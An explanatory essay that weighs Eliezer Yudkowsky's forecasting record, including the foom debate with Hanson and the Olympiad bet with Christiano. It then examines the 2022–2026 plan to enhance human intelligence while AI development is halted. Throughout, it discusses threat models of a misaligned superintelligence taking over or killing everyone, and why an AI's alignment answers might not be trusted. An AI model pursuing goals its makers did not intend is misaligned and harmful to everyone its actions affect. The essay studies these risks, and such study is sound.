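| 2011 | A small team with new insights would build the decisive AI in a basement | The leading projects cost billions of dollars |
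| 2021 | At least a 16 percent chance that AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | AI reached that level in July 2025 |

Yudkowsky's predictions about nanotechnology failed most clearly. His AI dates are harder to judge because some of them were goals. In *The Plan to Singularity*, for example, he called 2010 the probable deadline for finishing an AI before nanotechnology arrived, and said it was not the most likely completion date. Missing that deadline shows only that he failed at something extremely ambitious. By 2001 he also treated 2010 as a likely date for AI, although he called it only a guess.

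Yudkowsky's first opinion about who would build AI has held up better than his later ones. In 1999 he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and he expected programming tools to be the new industry's first big market. Both ideas look good now, but he soon switched to the idea that a private team would build AI, and by 2011 he was imagining it being built in a basement.

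He also doubted that anyone would get far by copying the brain's general style, with large and simple networks, without deeply understanding intelligence. He was wrong in 1999 to dismiss simple principles and a lot of hardware, but his later position is less clear. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, maintained that Yudkowsky never said neural networks couldn't work, only that they would be extremely dangerous and hard to make safe. Garfinkel had the impression that Yudkowsky had also expected methods based on logic and probability theory to be more powerful. The success of neural networks is strong evidence against that expectation, but not against the warning about safety.

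### Garfinkel's assessment

Garfinkel wrote the post after Yudkowsky published a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. The essay alarmed many readers, and Garfinkel thought some of them were relying more on Yudkowsky's authority than on his arguments.

The post gives six examples. Garfinkel considered two fairly clear failures, the predictions that nanotechnology would cause extinction and that Yudkowsky's own team would build an AI by about 2010. He considered three others more disputable. The first was Yudkowsky's confidence in the Hanson debate that AI progress would be sudden, would be confined to one project and would need little computing power. The second was that Yudkowsky had put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent when, in Garfinkel's view, the arguments still had large gaps. The third was his reliance on "coherence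 arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. The last of the six examples was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

The most extreme number came from the debate with Hanson, who asked about output growing by twenty orders of magnitude within a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded right only at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that pushing the AI to a critical point would take some years, that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and that it would improve further after that. As Garfinkel says, even this milder version is a very strong claim, and the brain's evolution is thin support for it.

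Garfinkel admitted that it might be unfair to bring up essays Yudkowsky finished when he was about twenty, though he added that twenty is not all that young. He included them because Yudkowsky's belief then resembled his current one, since in both cases he gave a new technology an unusually high chance of killing everyone soon, and because Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about the subject and organized his working life around it.

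Garfinkel concluded that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments and take the risk seriously, but should not give Yudkowsky's probability estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

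### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared citing the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old high-school essays. Yudkowsky had repeatedly disowned his pre-2003 views, including on his own website. Another commenter replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Habryka answered that people should still expect fewer mistakes of that kind from someone who has visibly learned from one.

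Both points are right, so it matters what Yudkowsky learned. As Garfinkel noted, Yudkowsky's 2008 essays about his youthful errors mostly discuss why he took so long to see that AI might be dangerous, not his dates. But he has cited the 1999 forecast, attributing it to "a certain teenaged futurist", so the charge that he never acknowledged it is a little too strong. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, added that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky probably expected AI later than most people who were worried about it. For example, he had expected computers to take longer to master the board game Go than Carl Shulman did. That suggests he had stopped expecting everything to happen right away, but it didn't make him more accurate about Go, since a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

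Habryka also objected to how Garfinkel chose his examples. Garfinkel had called them cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. Habryka was confident he could write a more damaging post of the same kind about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement whose forum published Garfinkel's post. In a long follow-up comment, Garfinkel explained that the examples were the ones that came to mind after he read old papers and mailing lists, and he conceded that the post had not properly supported its main claim about deference. He still rejected the comparison with a school essay, because few teenagers start an organization to stop the disaster they predict.

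No one can calculate a success rate from examples chosen this way. The examples can show that Yudkowsky is capable of being very confident about something false, but so are most people who write a lot.

The most important reply was that nearly everyone else had done worse at predicting whether AI would matter at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued that Yudkowsky's 1999 best guess of 2020 implied perhaps a 15 percent chance of superintelligent AI between 2025 and 2030. Most people at the time, he argued, would have said zero, and the wiser ones perhaps 1 percent. The 15 percent is Kokotajlo's reconstruction, since Yudkowsky never stated such a distribution. The comparison is still broadly fair, because someone who thought in 1999 that AI was about twenty years away and urgently needed attention was closer to the truth than someone who thought the subject ridiculous.

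Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, similarly said that most people have no mixed record on these questions because they never made large claims. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was often overconfident, but recommended following the general direction of his views more than almost anyone else's.

Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different skills, and that being early doesn't prove anyone is well calibrated. In one of his examples, someone says in 2020 that there is a 50 percent chance of nuclear war within five years. When Russia invades Ukraine, everyone else raises their estimate from almost nothing to a few percent. They have moved towards the pessimist, who may still have been much too confident. The number of people who now worry about AI is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky noticed something important, but weak evidence that his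 current estimate of the danger is right.

Some of the credit also belongs to others. One commenter quoted messages from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality and Nick Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. Bostrom's point later became central to Yudkowsky's own argument.

### The Olympiad bet

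Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expected a more gradual takeoff, spent part of late 2021 looking for a prediction they disagreed about. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would earn a gold medal under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16.

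Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credit for accuracy rather than money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that the odds in his favour would double, because he had called it twice as likely (16% against 8%). Someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky two to one. If AI failed, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit.

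In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored at silver-medal level on the International Math Olympiad, one point short of gold. A year later an experimental OpenAI model reached gold. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced a gold-level result a few days later.

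A prediction market had opened on the same question, and its page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, shows some confusion over the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of an AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted to count only an AI built before the 2025 contest. The market resolved in favour of AI, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, but neither of them predicted very well. Both had considered a gold medal unlikely, while early traders on the market had put the chance as high as 58 percent. Christiano had also given only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and he narrowly came out ahead on that question. DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem in 2024, after running for much longer than the students get, but under Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem, that year's hardest was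 the third, which the system failed to solve. In 2025 the hardest was the sixth, and both companies' models missed it.

Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because such a surprise would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people decide to put into a problem and less on slow, smooth increases in scale. But he also said the bet was a poor test. The gradual view predicts smooth progress in crowded, well-funded fields, and few people had worked on getting AI to prove theorems. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, so a jump would not have contradicted that view much. AI went from silver to gold in a year, which is fast but not obviously a jump.

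Yudkowsky and Christiano chose the Olympiad mainly because better tests take too long. Yudkowsky had suggested several events he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth. But if growth only speeds up shortly before superintelligence, Yudkowsky could not collect until just before the world ended, when winning would be of little use to him.

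### Who came off better in the debate with Hanson

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, is the most systematic review. It scores the smaller predictions that Yudkowsky and Hanson made between 2008 and 2013, but not the takeoff itself. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened next.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer, in 1a3orn's view |
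|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will improving one AI help to improve others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and a large store of knowledge | Hanson |

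1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better than Yudkowsky. Hanson's predictions were strongest on computing power. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Modern AI took off the following year, when researchers trained a large neural network on graphics chips.

Several readers disagreed with 1a3orn about knowledge sharing between AI systems. One thought it was nearly impossible for two language models to directly exchange what they know, and another said that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Others pointed out that hobbyists were already training small models on the output of large ones. On algorithms, one reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. This is plausible, but the claim about the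 desktop computer would still be wrong, because people with the right papers would have needed to build enormous machines.

Hanson would arguably have been just as surprised. He had praised Cyc because he thought people would have to enter a great deal of knowledge by hand before a machine could learn for itself, but language models learn from raw text. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), thought Hanson's position had become less relevant because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, thought Hanson's expectations about when AI would arrive looked bad, but that the world looked more like Hanson's predictions of continuous progress spread across many competitors.

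Hanson later conceded little. In 2011 he granted that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind, but he still thought that new designs deserved only a little credit for AI's recent successes. A year after his debate with Yudkowsky came out as a book, he wrote a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". Yudkowsky has said that events supported his views more than Hanson's.

One of 1a3orn's readers judged both of them more harshly, suggesting that a prediction may have been astrology if people still can't agree whether it came true after the time for it has passed.

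### How much the misses and hits are worth

Few of these predictions came with a probability, which makes it hard to say how bad a miss is. Nanotechnology is a partial exception, because Yudkowsky's timetable gave even odds of it by 2010. A sceptic who gave it 5 percent would have assigned 95 percent to what happened, against Yudkowsky's 50, so the miss improves the sceptic's odds of being the better forecaster by a factor of 1.9. The Olympiad result improved Yudkowsky's odds against Christiano by almost exactly the same factor. The most embarrassing prediction of his youth and his best-documented success therefore carry about the same weight, and neither should change anyone's mind very much. The miss counts far more against him if he was as certain as his prose sometimes sounded. At 95 percent, the factor would be 19.

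The early misses on nanotechnology, a seed AI and Flare all came from the same few years and the same belief that technological progress was about to speed up enormously. Counting them as separate failures makes the record look worse than it is.

If Yudkowsky had been right about how AI would develop but ten years too early in his dates, most of his argument would survive. His expectation that a small group could build it in a basement is a more serious error, because it was wrong about how AI would develop. He expected one project to leave the rest of the world behind partly because he thought the decisive steps would be insights, which a small group could have in private and implement on hardware it already owned. AI that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips is much harder to hide, and rivals with similar chips can follow.

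Yudkowsky's 1998 forecast that AI would overtake human enhancement should be scored separately, and it was correct. It was far from obvious at the time, since Vinge had called enhancement the easier route. But its accuracy is very little evidence about a sudden takeoff, since AI would have overtaken enhancement even if it had improved slowly and steadily, in many companies at once.

Yudkowsky's forecast of a takeoff lasting "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" is unresolved, and it implies unusually little about the years beforehand. Until an AI becomes good enough at improving itself, he expects life to go on more or less normally and most trends to continue, much as Christiano does. Years of ordinary progress are therefore only weak evidence against the forecast, which could prove correct even if he is wrong about nearly everything before the final weeks.

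## Human enhancement as an alternative to building superintelligent AI, 2022–2026

On 29 March 2023, Time magazine published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training large new AI models. He wrote that if he could write the laws freely, he might allow one exception, for AI that works only on biology and never learns from internet text. In an interview the next day, he said he did not expect anyone to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, within a few years. On a "sane planet", he said, people would shut AI development down and work on making humans smarter.

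He did not think that people on this planet would do so. He called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and doubted that genetically engineered children would have time to grow up. When Zvi Mowshowitz asked on Twitter that year what a new organization should study if it wanted to stop AI from killing everyone, Yudkowsky answered "Human intelligence augmentation" and listed methods that might work on adults. Researchers could search the genomes of geniuses for variants that still matter after the brain has formed. They could scan a brain into a computer and modify the copy, or link 64 people together with implants. They could try to disable the circuitry that people use to rationalize, which had been his favourite idea in 1996, though he now warned that much of this circuitry probably has useful functions too.

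### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They bring up enhancement in a late chapter and defend it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement. Put in order, their argument is:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so whoever builds the first one has to get its goals right on the first try.
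2. Today's researchers can't do this, and they can't reliably tell a plan that would work from one that only seems as if it would.
3. They can't hand the problem to an AI either. An AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
4. So every country has to stop developing more powerful AI.
5. The halt can't last forever. As the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies puts it, "Some other off-ramp will be needed."
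6. People somewhat smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might know when they really understand a problem. If there were many of them and they had years or decades, they might design a superintelligence that was safe.

AI researchers disagree about the first three steps, which take up most of the book. The enhancement plan depends on the sixth. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who often felt close to turning lead into gold. Knowing how to do it with nuclear physics ought to feel different from false confidence, but people are bad at noticing the difference. Einstein did much better when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people a step or two beyond Einstein might catch themselves rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

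The history of science gives this only mixed support. Isaac Newton, one of the most gifted people who ever lived, spent decades on alchemy. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics and never found one. Great intelligence evidently doesn't stop people from being confidently wrong. Intelligence greater than theirs might, but no known person has had it.

In a comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". Several readers answered that AI companies already have this plan, with machines in place of people, since OpenAI also hopes to leave alignment to smarter successors. They preferred machines because a company can test and restrict an AI in ways nobody would accept for a human. Another reader replied that enhanced people would start with roughly human values and need more intelligence, while an intelligent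 AI would still need the values. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's plan. His main objection to using AI for alignment is that nobody could trust its answer, and people have much more practice judging whether to trust other people.

### Which of his old objections still apply

In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted enhanced people to bring about superintelligence sooner. He still wants them to bring it about, but later and more safely. He and Soares write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

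Yudkowsky also now asks less of human enhancement. He and Soares point out that enhanced researchers would only have to become smart enough to design an AI properly, and would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. This answers some of his earlier objections better than others.

| Yudkowsky's earlier objection | How far it applies to the new plan |
|---|---|
| Evolution would already have made any simple major improvement (1996) | Weakly, if laboratories combine variants that people already carry |
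| Building an AI is easier than upgrading a brain (2006) | Fully, which is why he wants AI development to stop |
| Growing up, training and regulation take too long (2006) | Fully, so the halt has to provide the time |
| Stopping a technology requires everyone's agreement (2006) | Fully, and the plan now depends on getting it |
| An enhanced person might become insane or evil (2006) | Less, if the changes are small and gradual |
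| A brain may not tolerate a long series of upgrades (2009) | Less, since one or two steps might be enough |

On the first objection, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* offers an explanation of why evolution left room for improvement. Natural selection can reduce the number of slightly harmful mutations people carry only up to a point, and a laboratory might be able to remove more of them.

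The second objection reappears in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, and compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. The comparison is much the same as the earlier one between the 747 and the bird, but Yudkowsky now draws the opposite conclusion from it because he thinks the faster route kills everyone.

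The last objection is weaker than it was but still applies, because Yudkowsky and Soares want people beyond the top of the human range. In his 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that if someone tried to breed people nicer than anyone had ever been, "weird stuff will happen to those people", because human psychology did not evolve for it. The same reasoning applies to people smarter than anyone has ever been.

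### Why smarter people might reduce the risk

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, has examined the plan in more detail than Yudkowsky has. According to Mother Jones (2026), he spent seven years at MIRI working on how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing embryos. He has written two essays on whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would raise or lower the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with a broad human-like ability to think, wipes out humanity.

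*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives the reasons for optimism. One is that Yudkowsky recommends HIA, though this is weak evidence because his record is so uneven. Another is Bostrom's "reversal test". Benson-Tilsen asks whether making people less smart would reduce the risk, and answers no. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one, so making people smarter would probably reduce the risk.

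His first answer is not obvious, though. With fewer brilliant people, AI would probably have arrived later, and the risk might well be lower for some time. The test exposes a mere preference for the status quo well, but someone who thinks intelligence speeds up AI more than it speeds up safety has a consistent reason to answer yes.

He is more convincing when he explains why good outcomes need more intelligence than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but cutting in a way that helps takes a great deal of knowledge. People trying to build a powerful AI can also learn from repeated failures, because the failures are harmless until the AI becomes powerful. Those trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt, so they have to rely on careful thinking instead of trial and error.

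Enhanced people could also help without solving alignment. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal for help from biotechnologists and investors, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility that smarter politicians and officials might negotiate better treaties. Benson-Tilsen thinks smarter AI researchers might be safer, because they would more easily see where their work was leading. He adds that AI researchers would find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who were obviously smarter than they were said that AGI must not be built.

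A reader of his second essay pointed to evidence against these last hopes. Millions of people have an IQ above 145, and many must have heard the warnings about AI by now, but almost none of them work on the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, does not. The reader concluded that good judgement about what matters most has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. People have many reasons not to change careers, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it is a reason to doubt that a smarter population would automatically attend to AI risk.

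### The danger of speeding up AI

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of to expect HIA to make things worse, including several he doesn't believe. He assumes that anyone who wants the enhancement can have it, which makes the plan harder to defend because nobody can reserve the extra intelligence for good causes.

He divides AI research into two kinds. "Red" research means running methods that already work on huge numbers of chips, and "Blue" research means searching for fundamentally new ideas. Extra intelligence should help Blue research most, because it depends most on difficult ideas. Blue research is also much harder to police, since people can do it with an ordinary computer and a few friends to talk to, while a government can detect a large data centre by its demand for power and chips. Red research would also benefit, because enhanced people can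 gain money and status by working on it.

Efforts to restrain AI might benefit much less. Persuading voters and legislators takes time and patient explanation more than brilliance, and most of them have already been born, so they would not be enhanced. Alignment research also offers fewer useful experiments than research on making AI more capable, and is harder to divide among many people. Benson-Tilsen thinks it depends more on patience, humility and willingness to find flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests measure poorly.

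Even speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally would not help. Suppose that at the present pace people will know how to build a superintelligence in 20 years and how to align one in 40. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they will know how to build one in 10 years and how to align one in 20, so the danger would still come before the solution, and a decade sooner.

Benson-Tilsen replies that if society steers its smartest people into dangerous work, fixing that is itself a very hard problem that needs more intelligence. This reply is too convenient, because it turns every harm that intelligence does into an argument for more of it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply, which is that AI development has to stop first. They say enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even enhanced researchers would probably lose a race. If the halt held,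 alignment research could take its 40 years, or 20 with enhanced people. But the halt would have to stop Blue research too, and the enhanced people would be better than anyone else at doing that research in secret.

### Values and the misuse of power

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect modestly enhanced people to have strange values, since they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but think the problem is manageable if the people start out visibly kind, become smarter only slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

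The most powerful genetic methods can't meet the first two of these conditions. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow into a kind person, and a child from a heavily selected or edited embryo gets the whole enhancement at once. Making the changes gradually would take several generations of at least twenty years each. An institution could wait and choose kind adults from a large enhanced population, but the unkind adults would be just as smart, and they would be free to do as they liked.

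Benson-Tilsen adds that the first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless or ambitious, and might pass these attitudes on to their children. Teachers, friends and police have no experience of people so much smarter than themselves, and might not notice when an enhanced person was lying or mistaken. Enhanced people could become overconfident from always being the smartest person present. If they mostly associated with one another, they might all make the same mistake. He compares enhancing intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

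*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) rejects the idea that human origins make enhanced minds the safer choice. It considers people with IQs that might reach 300 or more, who would almost be a successor species. The objection is strong at that level, where shared ancestry may guarantee very little, and Yudkowsky expressed a similar fear of "insane gods" in 2009. It is weaker for people only somewhat more intelligent than John von Neumann, but it isn't clear what would make parents or governments stop there.

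### Who would have access

When The Wall Street Journal reported on embryo screening in 2025, the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely described a science-fiction plot in which rich people create a genetic "super caste" above everyone else. Vinge had the same fear in 1993. Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos* reproduces part of the Journal's report. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* connects Yudkowsky's position with the eugenics movement.

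Supporters of the plan differ on who should have access to the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access would be unworkable and wrong. He argues that a powerful technology lets a minority escape everyone else's control if only a few people can use it, whereas universal access also strengthens the majority that restrains wrongdoers.

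These are two different plans. A small team could concentrate on alignment, but it would hold enormous power if it succeeded. Open access would spread that power more widely, but it would supply recruits to AI projects as well as to alignment research. Open access would also be hard to achieve. According to the same newspaper report, parents in Silicon Valley were paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests of embryos in 2025. Subsidies could make the tests affordable, but most parents don't use IVF.

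### Whether enhanced people would come in time

In March 2023 a LessWrong post called *We have to Upgrade* argued that humans can have a good future only if they merge with machines before they lose control of AI. It gave a guess of about 15 years for the merger and about six for the loss of control. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) doubted that enhancement could help much. He wrote that much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is developing, so large gains in adults would be difficult to produce. Genetic engineering, he wrote, would take decades to have an effect and is therefore "only relevant for bets on long timelines for AI".

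Shulman also thought that enhanced people could not keep up with advanced AI for more than a few weeks or months, so any benefit would have to come from better decisions at the start, such as aligning the first powerful AIs. He was more hopeful about emulating whole brains, perhaps with help from early AI. But he warned that partial knowledge of the brain might help someone build a brain-like AI first, an argument similar to one Yudkowsky made in 2006. Implants might also be useful if they let American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty.

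A child born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, a normal age to begin serious research. Von Neumann was making important contributions at about 20, so an exceptional child might start in 2050. But nobody can yet produce the enhancement Yudkowsky wants. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's second essay, one participant guessed that a strong genetic method might be technically possible within 5 to 10 years, given roughly $200 million to $1 billion. Another guessed that even a modest gain would take 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before attempting more.

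The table assumes that AI development stops in 2027 and that the enhanced researchers then need ten years to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say "years or decades", so ten is near the low end.

| Assumption | Enhanced children born | They begin research | Ten years of research completed | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method ready in 2030, research from age 20 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 | 33 years |
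| Method ready in 2030, research from age 25 | 2030 | 2055 | 2065 | 38 years |
| Ten years to develop the method, research from 25 | 2037 | 2062 | 2072 | 45 years |
| The same, but a test generation grows up first | 2057 | 2082 | 2092 | 65 years |

Without a halt, the plan works only if AI progress turns out to be slow. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, when the children in the first two rows would not yet have been conceived. Even the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would be too early for them. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of an AGI that turns on humanity by 2050 at only about 20 percent, which gives anyone who agrees with him good reason to start now.

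Benson-Tilsen has argued that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even for people who expect AI soon. If there is a 2 percent chance that the first superintelligence arrives between 2055 and 2065, having enhanced researchers by 2055 instead of 2065 would help in those 2 percent of cases, provided the researchers could prevent a disaster. The logic is sound, and a percentage point matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. But money spent on enhancement can't be spent on making the halt happen, which would help in many more cases.

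One reader of *We have to Upgrade* had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancing intelligence, but switched to AI safety after coming to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away and AI much closer. The reader concluded that a given amount of effort would add more time before AI arrived than it would cut from the research on enhancement.

A halt of 33 to 65 years would be difficult to maintain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since then. Humanity has survived those failures of nonproliferation, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a single failure of the halt would kill everyone.

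Limiting the number of chips would not be enough either. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that even under a fixed limit on computing power, AI would become more capable as training methods improved. Even if the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved only every five years, it would fall nearly 200-fold in 38 years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or suppress the research itself, and eventually a small illegal project would need no more hardware than an ordinary business owns.

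Yudkowsky asked for methods that work on adults in 2023 because they would shorten the halt by about twenty years, but these methods have the least evidence behind them.

### Supporters and other critics

Most of the plan's committed supporters belong to the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. The Berkeley Genomics Project held a gathering at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that serves as a base for the community (Undark, 2026). Some parents are already acting on similar ideas. The Daily Beast reported that Stephen Hsu told The Wall Street Journal that some clients want to create smarter humans who will "make AI safe". The founders of Bootstrap Bio, a company that hoped to edit embryos for intelligence, wrote that everyone's life might depend on a few hundred people clever enough to control AI. The company has since closed for lack of money.

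Larger sums come from technology investors. Mother Jones names Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, Brian Armstrong and Vitalik Buterin as backers of companies that screen embryos or hope to edit them. But all five also invest heavily in AI, which Yudkowsky wants to stop. The editing companies that Altman and Armstrong have funded say they aim to prevent disease.

Geneticists and psychologists quoted in the same report doubt that the technology is ready. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, calls selecting embryos for intelligence "pretty impossible" at present. Fyodor Urnov, who develops gene therapies at Berkeley, thinks companies that talk about preventing disease by editing embryos really want "baby improvement". Australia, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States also prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos, so governments would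 have to legalize them while banning most AI development, which they now allow.

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but reject Yudkowsky's remedy. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, a sceptic asked why a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the person would design the AI's goals before it exists rather than control it afterwards. The sceptic also thought that anyone who could usefully connect neurons to silicon could use the silicon to build a superintelligence, so the halt would have to cover the more ambitious implants too.

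Asterisk's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, reports that more mainstream AI safety organizations see the book as rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that governments can't carry out and that would wreck the world economy if they did. This criticism is mainly about the halt, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider much more urgent than enhancement. They say they will work with anyone who supports a halt, including people who think enhancing human intelligence should be illegal.
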